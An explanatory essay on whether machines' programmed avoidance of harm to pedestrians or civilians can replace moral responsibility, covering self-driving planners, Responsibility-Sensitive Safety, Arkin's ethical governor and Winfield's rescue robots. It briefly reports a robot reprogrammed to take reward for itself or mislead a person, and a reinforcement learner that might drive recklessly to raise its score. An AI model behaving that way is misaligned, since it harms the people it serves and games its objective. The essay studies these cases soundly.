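# Can programmed sensitivity to protected categories replace moral responsibility in machines?

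## What the question asks

A self-driving car brakes when its software detects a pedestrian. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without human intervention once activated, can hold fire on people whom its software classes as civilians. Both machines avoid harming a certain class of people without needing to understand what an injury is or why it matters to the person injured. Philosophers and engineers in machine ethics, which studies how machines ought to behave toward people and how to build machines that do, have argued for two decades about the moral worth of such behaviour. They disagree partly about whether reliably avoiding harm can replace moral responsibility, which an agent has when others can fittingly praise or blame it for what it does.

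"Programmed responsibility" here means a machine's built-in or trained disposition to avoid harming members of specified classes, such as pedestrians or civilians, regardless of what the machine understands. Those classes are its protected categories. The term has no settled use among philosophers or engineers. Its nearest relatives are functional morality, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's name for a machine's capacity to assess and respond to moral challenges, and two weaker notions of machine responsibility, functional responsibility and quasi-responsibility. The term is a little generous, since a disposition to brake is not obviously responsibility of any kind.

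### Four senses of "responsible"

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, distinguishes three senses of "responsibility" using the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison across a laboratory. A fly gets into her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks, and several colleagues die. She is causally responsible because her stumble was part of the chain of events that led to the deaths. She also has role responsibility because her job carries duties, such as checking the tubes for cracks and making sure the room is sealed. Moral responsibility would make her a rightful candidate for blame or punishment, but few people would condemn her for an accident caused by a fly. If she instead belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose, she would be morally responsible for the same deaths.

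The chapter leaves aside legal responsibility, which concerns what a court can make someone pay or suffer. The laboratory's owner might owe the families compensation for the accident even if nobody did anything blameworthy, because many legal systems hold people who keep dangerous substances liable without fault.

The four senses of responsibility are loosely related. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had some part in it, though the part can be indirect. Someone who ordered the poisoning shares the blame even if she never touched the tube. Someone who neglects the duties of a role may deserve blame for doing so. A person can also cause a death without deserving blame, as the stumbling scientist does. When a self-driving car runs into a cyclist, we can easily say that the car was a cause of the injury, that its engineers had duties, and that a court may order the manufacturer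 to pay. These claims leave open whether anyone is morally responsible, and whether the car could be.

Whether a person is morally responsible usually depends on control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists three conditions that most analyses share: a causal connection that gives the person some control over the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. The first and third can be grouped together because both concern control, one over events and the other over oneself. A person who could not have prevented an accident has an excuse, and so does a person who acted under coercion.

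Ignorance is also an excuse, but only when the person isn't to blame for it. A driver who runs a red light isn't excused by never having heard of the rule, because drivers are expected to know it. What people ought to know also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control of it when it spread much faster than he had expected. His surprise had some force as an excuse at the time, but it would have none for a programmer who did the same today.

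How much control a person needs, and when, is more disputed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She cannot steer at the moment of impact, but the chapter holds her responsible because she knew the risk and chose to drive. It concludes that responsibility does not require control over a course of events once it has begun. The driver does seem responsible, but the example moves the control condition to an earlier moment more than it removes it, since she controlled whether to get into the car. Similarly, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon cannot guide it afterwards, but he could have chosen not to launch it.

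### What kind of agent the machines might be

A judgement of responsibility connects someone who acts with someone the act affects. A moral agent is a being that can have duties and whose conduct others can judge as right or wrong. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. A newborn child is a patient but not an agent, while an ordinary pedestrian is both. The question here concerns the car and the weapon as possible agents. Whether a machine could ever be a patient is a separate question.

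Accounts of moral agency differ on what an agent needs, including whether it must be open to blame. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, report a demanding definition from the philosopher Kenneth Himma. He says a moral agent must be able to make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules and apply them correctly in the standard cases. He adds that it must be conscious. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders require much less. On their view, a machine can be a moral agent, and "accountable", if it is the source of an act that is open to moral assessment, whereas responsibility would also require the right intentions. They compare such machines to dogs, which people train or scold without thinking them morally responsible, whether the dog saves a life or wrecks the furniture. The car is not a moral agent by Himma's definition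 but may well be one by Floridi and Sanders's, although even then nobody could blame it. Their "accountable" means something like "open to correction", which is much weaker than having to answer to a victim.

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the philosopher James Moor (2009), grades machines without first settling what a moral agent is. The lowest grade, the ethical impact agent, covers any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. The robot jockeys that ride camels in Qatar are also ethical impact agents, because they reduce the demand for child riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are the device that warns a pilot when the ground is near and the cash machine that checks an account before paying out.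 He calls this a kind of built-in virtue and says machines can have built-in vices too, such as a computer that a virus has made send spam.

An explicit ethical agent can identify ethically relevant information in various situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor describes it as acting from ethics, whereas the cash machine only acts according to ethics. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are about something). Moor's main example is a normal adult human.

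The car and the weapon are both ethical impact agents, as almost any machine is. Both are also implicit ethical agents, because braking and holding fire are responses that designers programmed or training produced. Using "civilian", a category from the law of war, does not by itself make the weapon an explicit ethical agent, because the label can simply trigger a fixed response, as "pedestrian" does in the car. For example, the law also protects a wounded soldier who has surrendered, but a weapon whose only rule concerns civilians has no rule against firing on him. An explicit ethical agent would have to recognise that the reasons for sparing civilians also apply to him.

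Moor thinks that full ethical agents are too high a target for engineers and implicit ones too low, and he mentions armed drones operating near civilians as a case that calls for more than implicit agents. On responsibility, he claims only that people could hold a robot causally responsible for what it did and then repair or reprogram it, which is maintenance and involves no blame. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent and that an autopilot may not be an agent at all. His classification can still describe how machines work, but the objection means that calling a car an "implicit ethical agent" is not evidence that the car could be morally responsible.

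Wallach and Allen rate machines on two scales, where Moor sorts them into kinds. The scales are autonomy, meaning how far a machine acts without a person directing it, and sensitivity to moral considerations. The magazine Yale Scientific illustrates this with household objects: a hammer has neither autonomy nor sensitivity, while a thermostat senses the temperature and can turn on the furnace by itself. A machine can be high on one scale and low on the other. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy and almost no moral sensitivity, and the reverse is true of a computer program that teaches medical ethics.

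Wallach and Allen call a machine's morality operational when its designers have foreseen the situations it will meet and fixed its responses in advance. They call it functional when the machine has to do some of the assessing itself. By their standard, quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Moral Machines*, moral agents regulate their behaviour in light of the harms they may cause or the duties they may neglect. The reviewer notes that this standard is deliberately lower than full conscious moral agency.

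The car has high autonomy on the road but narrow sensitivity. It can tell a person from a lamp post, and perhaps a person about to step off the kerb from one who is waiting. The weapon has autonomy over a graver decision, and its sensitivity is limited to sorting people into civilians and others. Both probably fall between operational and functional morality, because their designers chose the categories but could not list every situation in which the machine would have to apply them.

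The sensitivity scale is ambiguous, though, as the thermostat shows. People install a thermostat for comfort, but it responds to temperature. The car likewise responds to human shape and movement as proxies, detectable features used in place of what matters morally, in this case a person who can be hurt. The car can be described as sensitive to a moral consideration or to something that usually accompanies one, and both descriptions predict the same behaviour on most days. In *Moral machines*, Wallach and Vallor make a related point about engineers who hope to align very capable AI systems with human values. They argue that the terms these engineers use, such as "utility function" and "system goal", have no intrinsic ethical significance.

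### Two senses of "protected"

"Protected" has two established meanings, and both apply to these machines. In the law of war, and in "protected category" as used here, it describes a class that others must shield from harm. In discrimination law, it describes a characteristic, such as age, sex or race, that may not be a reason to treat people differently.

A machine can succeed in one sense and fail in the other. Suppose a car brakes for every pedestrian but reacts to children half a second later than to adults. It gives pedestrians some protection but treats them unequally by age. The two senses can also conflict. A weapon that counted every man of fighting age as a combatant would be using sex and age, which are protected in the second sense, to decide who is protected in the first. Making the machine ignore such characteristics is not enough either. A careful driver slows down more for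 a small child near the kerb than for an adult, because the child is more likely to run out, and few people would call that discrimination.

### Three things that sensitivity might replace

"Can programmed sensitivity replace moral responsibility?" runs together three claims. Each needs different evidence.

Substitution in conduct is the claim that programmed sensitivity protects people as well as a responsible agent would. The claim concerns results, so its defenders need not say what goes on inside the machine. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) set engineers a similar task. They want machines to act as if they were moral agents, and they leave for later the question of whether they are. They observe that a machine that causes harm in ignorance may be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire, but that its blamelessness does not protect the people it could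 harm. They conclude that an autonomous system must be "cognizant" of possible harmful consequences. The word can mean that the machine predicts a collision, or that it understands why a collision is bad for the person hit. Good conduct plainly requires the prediction, but it is much harder to say whether it also requires the understanding.

In a reply to Colin Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), the philosopher Jonathan Dancy argued that people want machines to pick the option a wise or virtuous person would pick, and that a machine could do this without having the concept of an appropriate option. He did not think this would be easy, since a slight difference between two situations can change what is right. He added that a virtuous person who has to neglect one duty for a greater one regrets it, but that people need not look for such regret in a machine.

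That last remark marks where substitution in agency begins. This is the claim that a machine with programmed sensitivity is itself responsible, or nearly so. Dancy's machine could choose perfectly and still not be a responsible agent, if being one takes some understanding of what one has done to someone. Substitution in accountability concerns the people left to deal with the damage. It holds that with programmed sensitivity, there is never a harm that someone ought to answer for but nobody can.

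A hypothetical case shows how the three kinds of substitution can differ. A fleet of self-driving cars hits a tenth as many pedestrians per mile as human drivers do. One of the cars runs down a man carrying a sheet of plywood, because the board hides his outline and the software classifies him as debris. Substitution in conduct still holds across the fleet, even though an attentive driver would probably have stopped for this man. Substitution in agency fails, because the car did not understand that it was hitting anyone, and its makers will retrain it without supposing that it should feel sorry. Substitution in accountability depends on what the engineers knew or could have foreseen. If they had seen test reports about people carrying boards and released the software anyway, the man's family can hold them responsible. If nobody could have foreseen the error, there may be no one to hold responsible.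 A drunk driver is the reverse case, since he drives far worse than the fleet but is a responsible agent who can be made to answer for his conduct.

A responsibility gap arises when someone seemingly should be responsible for a harm but nobody fittingly can be. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow later applied the idea to autonomous weapons. Anyone who finds such a gap in the plywood case has already rejected substitution in agency, because there would be no gap if the family could fittingly blame the car.

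## How a machine is made to avoid harming a protected category

In the plywood case, the software classified a man as debris before the car's pedestrian rule or brakes came into play, and neither of those was faulty. A machine avoids harming people through a series of steps, and each step can use only what the previous one passes on.

### From sensor to brake

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides a self-driving car's work into sensing, planning and acting. Splitting these stages further shows where a protected category comes in. Suppose a woman steps off the kerb. Cameras, radar or laser scanners measure light and distance. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, converts the measurements into a label and often a probability, such as a 97% chance of "pedestrian". A prediction program estimates where she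 will be over the next few seconds, in the simplest case by assuming that she keeps the same speed and direction. A planner then compares the car's possible manoeuvres, and a controller converts the chosen one into steering and brake pressure.

In a self-driving car, the classifier assigns the category and the planner acts on it. The planner receives only a label, a position and a speed, and its designers decide beforehand how the label affects its behavior. They might program it to leave more room for pedestrians than for bollards, or to give way to pedestrians on residential streets. If the classifier mislabels a pedestrian, the car can hit that person even when the planner follows its instructions perfectly. An autonomous weapon works in much the same way, but its classifier sorts people into combatants and others, and its planner determines whether to fire.

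### Penalties, prohibitions and vetoes

Designers can make the planner account for harm by assigning it a penalty. Suppose they assign a penalty of 1,000 to hitting a pedestrian and a penalty of 1 to braking when nobody is there. Let p be the probability that the object ahead is a pedestrian whom the car will hit unless it brakes. The expected penalty is 1,000p for driving on and 1 − p for braking, so braking has the lower expected penalty when p exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

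This car drives on when it estimates a 0.0005 probability of hitting someone. Over a million such encounters, it would hit about 500 people if nothing changed its estimate before impact. Designers who find that unacceptable can raise the penalty for a collision to a million. The car will then brake when the chance is about one in a million, so in practice it will brake for shadows and plastic bags. The pedestrians are the same in both cases, and their protection depends on a number that the designers chose partly with passengers' comfort in mind.

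Many planners learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as possible. Designers can build the penalty into the reward. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving with RICS-Assisted MEC* (2025) does this with a term called "Penalty", which it describes as a sufficiently large positive number. It is hard to say how large the number needs to be.

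In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) consider how large the penalty for an accident must be when a car is learning to overtake. An ordinary attempt scores between −1 and 1, depending on how well it goes, and an accident scores −r. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the average score by p times r. When that product is very small, the program may score better by driving recklessly and completing more overtakes. Limiting accidents to one in a billion attempts therefore requires a penalty far greater than a billion.

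A penalty of that size makes learning very hard. The variance of the scores, which measures how widely they spread, grows roughly with p times r squared. With an accident probability p of one in a billion and a penalty r of ten billion, the variance is about 100 billion, while the variance of the ordinary scores alone can't exceed 1. The program would also need about a billion attempts, on average, to encounter one accident it could learn from.

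Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues concluded that safety rules should sit outside the learning process. In their design, the learned part of the planner produces only "desires": a target speed, a position in the lane, and a choice for each nearby car of whether to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear. A second part, which does not learn, looks for the path that best fits those desires while satisfying hard constraints, which no amount of reward can outweigh. One constraint rules out any path that leaves the road, and another rules out any path that comes close to where another vehicle will be at about the same time. They tested the design in a simulation of a road where traffic merges from both sides, and presented the result as a demonstration that others could not reproduce because the software was proprietary.

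A constraint like this is absolute only relative to the planner's information. The car cannot choose a path that leads into another vehicle's predicted position, but that prediction may be wrong.

Engineers also use "constraint" in a weaker sense, for a limit on the average amount of unsafe behaviour during training. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, object that a car trained under such a limit still has a high chance of entering an unsafe state, and they propose limits over both short and long stretches of driving. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*, calculate one adjustment for efficiency and another for safety at each round of training, then combine the two with as little conflict as possible.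 They report "near-zero" violations of the safety constraints in simulated multi-lane traffic, which is a good result for a learned system but falls short of a prohibition.

Another option is to leave the planner as it is and add a separate checker, a program that inspects each proposed action and can veto it. The checker can be much simpler than the planner, so engineers can examine it line by line even when the planner is a neural network that nobody fully understands. After a veto, though, the machine needs a fallback action. A weapon can nearly always hold fire, but a car moving at 10 metres per second keeps going if it does nothing, and braking hard may cause a crash behind it. A checker for cars therefore needs rules for choosing a fallback action as well as rules for vetoing.

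### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt to write such rules for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017. They put the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and assumed that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Proving that level of safety from accident statistics would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again each time they changed the planning software. They proposed instead to prove mathematically that the car's decisions are safe.

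What they try to capture in formulas is the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when they do things that could harm others. They reduce it to five rules of common sense:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
- Be careful where you cannot see well.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

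The first rule becomes a minimum distance. For a stationary object ahead, the reasoning goes as follows. A car is travelling at speed v and needs a response time ρ before it starts to brake. In the worst case it is still accelerating during that time, at a rate of a, so it covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, and a vehicle braking steadily from a given speed needs a distance equal to that speed squared, divided by 2b. Adding the two distances gives:

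d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b)

A car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour), with a response time of half a second, a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 6 m/s², needs 5.25 metres to respond and about 10.1 metres to brake, or 15.3 metres in all. If the object ahead is a moving car, the full formula subtracts the distance that car would need to stop if it braked as hard as the rules allow.

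The same formula applies to a standing pedestrian. With a speed of zero, a delay of half a second, and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², she could move half a metre before stopping again. A car on a residential street must always be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around her, so the car in the example would have to begin its response almost 16 metres away.

When the gap falls below the minimum, the situation is classed as "dangerous" and the car must make a "proper response". It must begin braking at the required rate by the end of its response time and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues prove that if every road user always responds properly, no collisions happen. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to confirm part of this result, that cars following the rules do not collide along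 the direction of travel.

These proofs apply only to cars that fit the assumptions, which people choose. If the response time in the example is one second instead of half a second, the distance rises from 15.3 to 23 metres. If ice limits braking to 2 m/s², it rises to 35.5 metres. Without an assumption about how hard the car in front can brake, the model would have to treat every moving car as if it were already standing still, and traffic would jam. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues acknowledge the trade-off between safety and useful driving, and they ask regulators to set the values. The formulas therefore still depend on human judgement, as the penalty of 1,000 did, but they make it more visible, so a regulator can argue about whether the response time should be half a second or one second.

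RSS defines responsibility narrowly. A road user is responsible for an accident if it failed to make the proper response. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed and assume that she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out while the car is still at a safe distance, it must brake, but if it is too close to stop, it is not responsible for hitting her. The verdict depends on distances, speeds and who had priority, not on what the driver knew or intended, so the definition applies equally well to human drivers and computers.

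RSS is closest to role responsibility, because it sets out the duties of someone on the road and identifies who broke them. It does not make the car blameworthy. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a formal logic of duties, interprets it as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. It calls both notions social because they depend on what a particular society accepts.

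RSS can also leave an accident without a responsible party. For example, a car follows another at a proper distance, the front car swerves at the last moment, and the rear car hits a stationary vehicle that had been hidden from view. RSS allowed the rear car to drive as if the front car were keeping a proper distance from whatever was ahead. The front car broke the rules but hit nothing, and Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues are unsure whether anyone can blame it for a collision between two other cars. RSS similarly allows a car to drive as if a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not run into its path. Many drivers would slow down outside a school anyway. RSS could require the same, since its assumptions about hidden road users can vary by place, but only if somebody anticipates the need at that school.

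In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues noted that the car industry had a standard for faulty hardware and software but none for the safety of decisions made by a car that is working properly, and they proposed RSS to fill that gap. Engineers have since built on it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, cites a software library meant as a step towards standardising the safety of self-driving cars, several designs that use safety rules as a layer around a planner, and a version that allows for uncertainty in what the car perceives. The last matters most for protected categories, because the original proofs about planning assume an accurate picture of the road.

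### Arkin's ethical governor

In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology used US Army funding to design a checker for weapons. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The checker sits between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out.

The governor first turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a hospital. It then applies three tests. The weapon must have identified the target with at least the level of certainty that people set before the mission. No prohibition may apply, whether from the law of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, or from the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when it may fire. At least one obligation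 to attack must apply, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, and a human being must have written it down. If any test fails, the weapon holds fire.

The design covers wounded and surrendering soldiers, whom a rule about civilians alone would miss. If a target has surrendered or is out of action, the governor reclassifies him as a non-combatant and tells friendly forces to take him prisoner. The governor depends on other software to recognise a surrender. The encoded laws of war are harder to edit than the orders for a mission, because changing them takes two people's authorisation.

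If an attack passes these tests, a program estimates its collateral damage, meaning harm to people and buildings other than the target. Designers rate the military importance of the target from 1 to 5. At 1 the governor permits no collateral damage, at 2 a low level, at 3 and 4 a medium level, and at 5 a high level. The program starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release point that does the least collateral damage. It moves to a less effective weapon only if it finds no acceptable point for the first one. Arkin and his colleagues called these ratings and the data about weapons hypothetical.

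The governor was demonstrated on a simulated drone whose control program was designed to propose an attack on every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. The rule protected the graves, so the humane-looking result depended on where the mourners stood. The rule would not have applied to them in an open field inside the permitted zone.

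In the other scenario, an enemy convoy stopped near a hospital, a crowded apartment block and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the target had an importance of 2 and the expected damage was low. The drone also carried a missile, to which the designers had assigned a danger radius for non-combatants of 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. The missile was far less likely to destroy the convoy, and under the program's procedure the search ended before reaching it.

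The taxi scenario combines a prohibition and a penalty in one machine. No military advantage can override the prohibition around the hospital, but harm to the people in the taxi is only a quantity to reduce, within a limit that rises with the importance of the target. The patients and the passengers are all civilians, so belonging to a protected category does not determine how strongly someone is protected. This difference may be defensible, since the law of war also treats an attack on a hospital differently from unintended deaths near a military target. However, it makes "the weapon is programmed to spare civilians" a poor description of what the governor does.

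The demonstration showed that the program's logic works when its information is right, but it did not test whether a drone can tell a combatant from a civilian, because the simulation supplied those labels. Arkin and his colleagues described accurate identification as a major assumption of their research. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) group Arkin's work with the many projects in robot ethics that had stopped at theory or simulation. Winfield, Michael and colleagues report in *Machine Ethics* that a version of the governor later ran on a real robot, but in health care. The robot listened to a patient and an adviser and stepped in if, for example, the patient shouted or the adviser suggested a drug that had caused a reaction before.

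Arkin did not present the governor as responsible for attacks. Its procedure runs only if someone has already "assumed" responsibility for the attack. The wider design, as Communications of the ACM describes it, adds a "responsibility advisor" that includes an override. Arkin's larger hope concerned the conduct of robots, which his publisher, Routledge, said could "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity".

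### Robots that rescue

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, tested a simpler mechanism on real robots. He, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu wanted to find out whether a robot could prevent harm by predicting it. The A-robot shared an arena with the H-robot, which stood in for a human and was heading for a hole. The A-robot carried what Winfield called a consequence engine, which internally simulated each of its possible next moves along with the likely movements of the H-robot. A set of rules then ranked the outcomes by the harm they involved. Their paper, *Towards an ethical robot*, reports that the A-robot would sometimes choose actions that compromised its own safety.

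When one H-robot was in danger, the A-robot saved it every time in dozens of runs. Winfield (2014) also reports 33 runs in which two H-robots were sent towards danger at once. The A-robot saved one of them in 16 runs and both in 3, but in 14 it hesitated and saved neither. It kept recalculating which move was best, so a small shift in position could make it abandon one rescue for the other until it was too late for both. Its rule against allowing harm applied equally to both H-robots and included nothing to make it stick with a choice. A lifeguard unsure which of two swimmers to save first would still know that going back and forth between them is the worst plan.

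A programmer could easily fix this, for instance by making the robot finish any rescue it starts, but the fix would be another rule that a person thought of after seeing the failure. The A-robot also didn't have to do the hardest part of the job, which is working out which objects could come to harm and what would harm them. Winfield and colleagues point out that real robots would have to perceive such risks for themselves, and that the same situation is more dangerous for a frail old person than for a fit one.

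Winfield calls his robot an "ethical zombie". Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves like a human being but has no experiences, whereas Winfield's point is mainly about choice. In the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016), he says that the robot behaves ethically because its makers programmed it to, not because it chooses to. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), he also says that it cannot justify its decisions afterwards. He still thinks the word "ethical" fits, and he told the magazine Elektor that being programmed to behave ethically does not make a robot's behaviour any less ethical.

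Winfield goes further and classes the robot as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's scheme, because it compares possible outcomes against rules about harm. This seems generous, since Moor's explicit agents can resolve ethical conflicts and this robot failed to do so in 14 of 33 runs. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom Winfield consulted, said more modestly that the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, consequences, but that this does not make it able to choose the right action all things considered.

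Some critics say that such robots are safer than others but not ethical. Winfield and his colleagues reply that when a passer-by stops a distracted child from walking into a hole in the pavement, the act keeps the child safe but is also moral because of the intention behind it. They accept that a robot has no intentions and point to those of its designers instead. This reasonably explains why building the robot might be a good deed, but it gives the robot no more moral standing than a fence around the hole, which was also put there with good intentions.

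Another experiment by Winfield shows more plainly how a robot's behaviour depends on its designers. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes a guessing game with two humanoid robots. One stood in for a person choosing between two buttons, and the other was an assistant that had the correct answer. The assistant predicted which button the "person" was heading for and pointed out the right one if she was about to make a mistake. The researchers then made a small change to how the assistant valued the outcomes it predicted. In one version it ignored her interests and took the reward for itself, and in another it steered her towards the wrong button. Its ability to predict what would happen to her was the same in every version.

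People can misuse such knowledge too, and a confidence trickster may understand his victim's hopes better than her friends do. But fully understanding harm includes treating harm to someone as a reason not to cause it. The assistant predicted losses accurately, but its programmers controlled the setting that determined whether it prevented or caused them. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent the misuse of such robots, that legislation is needed, and that humans must always be responsible for making robots behave well.

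## The argument that avoiding harm is enough

Winfield's A-robot did not know what falling into a hole would be like, but most people would be glad to have it guard a real one. Some philosophers and engineers think that, in general, it hardly matters whether a machine understands harm as long as it reliably avoids harming people.

1. Moral responsibility matters because holding agents responsible guides their conduct.
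2. Two things guide conduct: sensitivity to the right features of a situation, and correction after mistakes.
3. A machine can have that sensitivity, and respond to that correction, without understanding harm.
4. So, for the purposes that make responsibility matter, the machine needs nothing more.

This argument is a composite, and few authors would defend every step. It is valid only if "because" in the first step means "only because". If responsibility also matters for some other reason, a perfectly guided machine might still lack something people care about.

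### Whether blame has any other point

The idea that praise and blame serve to regulate behaviour is old. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, finds it in Hobbes, Hume and several more recent philosophers. A mother who scolds her son for hitting his sister wants him to stop, and if he does, the scolding has worked.

But suppose a drunk driver kills a girl and the crash leaves him paralysed. He will never drive again, so blame cannot improve his driving. The girl's parents blame him anyway, and few people would say they are mistaken. A defender of the argument can answer that blaming him affects other drivers, and that a society that blamed only people who were likely to reoffend would deter very few. That is probably true, and it explains why the parents' blame is useful. But the parents are holding what he did to their daughter against him, and deterrence is a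 poor description of that.

The philosopher P. F. Strawson made a similar argument in his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, the starting point for much later work on responsibility. He accepted that blame has useful effects but denied that they fully account for it, because blame also expresses beliefs about what people have done and what they deserve.

Defenders can reply that people may want remorse and apology from one another, but they only want a machine to behave well. This is plausible for a lift, but less so for the car that ran down the man carrying plywood, because his family wants more than a software update. The argument then supports only a narrower conclusion, that programmed sensitivity can take over responsibility's role in guiding behaviour.

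### Whether sensitivity and correction are enough to guide conduct

Much careful driving doesn't require thinking about pain. A driver who brakes when a ball rolls into the road has learned that children run after balls, perhaps because an instructor once shouted at him. A car can learn the same association. When a human driver nearly hits a cyclist, only he becomes more careful, but engineers can use one car's near miss to retrain every car in a fleet.

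The weakness is that correction comes only after a mistake, and only if somebody notices it. Gogoshin finds the same limits in human praise and blame, which act directly only on what someone has already done and pick out behaviour that is visibly better or worse than normal. A warning can cover future situations, but only those that the person giving it can foresee and describe.

Parents and teachers get around this problem by explaining to children why hitting people is wrong, in the hope that the children will come to respond to the reason itself. A teenager who understands the reason does not need a separate lesson about people carrying plywood. A machine that cannot use the explanation needs either that lesson or training examples close enough to the case. Perhaps a large enough collection of examples would cover unusual cases almost as well as understanding does. That is an empirical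 question, and a defender of the argument who bets on it is claiming only that the machine will behave well.

### Whether a machine can have both

The machines described so far show that the third step holds in simple settings. The A-robot responded to another robot's danger, and engineers could have corrected its dithering without teaching it anything about suffering. How far this extends to ordinary life is less certain. Gogoshin says she lacks the expertise to judge whether engineers can program moral norms or get machines to learn them, though she takes some encouragement from self-driving cars.

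The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* that the hardest things to automate are perceptual skills that people share with animals. A program can readily suggest a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, but it has trouble detecting that a patient is in pain. It can check a tax return more easily than it can recognise a signature on a cheque. Computer vision has improved a great deal since he wrote, but the plywood case is consistent with his view because it was a failure of perception.

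If most failures are like that one, machines need better perception more than they need moral understanding. But the two can't always be separated. Telling a soldier who is surrendering from one who is reaching for a weapon requires some idea of how frightened people behave, and an observer who knows what it is to fear death has an advantage. A machine might still learn the distinction from examples, but "sensitivity to the right features" may be much harder to achieve in a weapon than in a car on a quiet street.

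### Morality without minds

Several philosophers have argued that machines could count as moral agents, which is a stronger claim than that they could behave well. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) define moral agency without reference to minds and call the result "mind-less morality". On their account, an agent is interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can also change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.

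Floridi and Sanders imagine two agents, H and W, looking after hospital patients. Both respond to the patients' condition, make flexible decisions and revise their procedures in light of earlier treatments. H kills a patient, and W cures one. One agent is human and the other is software, but an observer who sees only this behaviour cannot tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that if one is a moral agent, so is the other.

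The conclusion depends heavily on what the observer can see, which they call the level of abstraction. Their example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the computer scientist Donald Michie made from matchboxes and beads. Menace has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. The operator chooses each move by drawing a bead at random. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads for the moves it made, and if it wins or draws, he adds more of them. Eventually Menace stops losing. Someone who watches a single game sees no learning, so at that level Menace isn't adaptable and isn't an agent. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees it improve, so at that level it is an agent. Someone who reads the instructions sees a person moving beads according to fixed rules, so at that level Menace is again not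 an agent.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses this feature to argue against Floridi and Sanders by distinguishing the user's view of a program from the designer's. A program controlled by an unchangeable table of instructions may look like an agent to a user, but the designer can see that it is executing the table. The paper therefore denies that the program is a moral agent and holds the designer fully responsible for what it does. Floridi and Sanders can reply that most users never see the code and have to deal with the machine as it appears to them. That is a reasonable basis for a user to decide whether to trust the machine, but a poor one for assigning responsibility, because the machine could count as an agent on the day of an accident and stop counting as one when a court orders the manufacturer to hand over the code.

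Floridi and Sanders define an agent as good if all its actions respect a threshold and evil if any action violates it. For a car, the threshold might be a minimum distance from pedestrians. The definition is easy to apply to software but oddly strict. A fleet that hit a tenth as many pedestrians as human drivers do would count as evil, and so would a driver who brushed against one cyclist in forty years.

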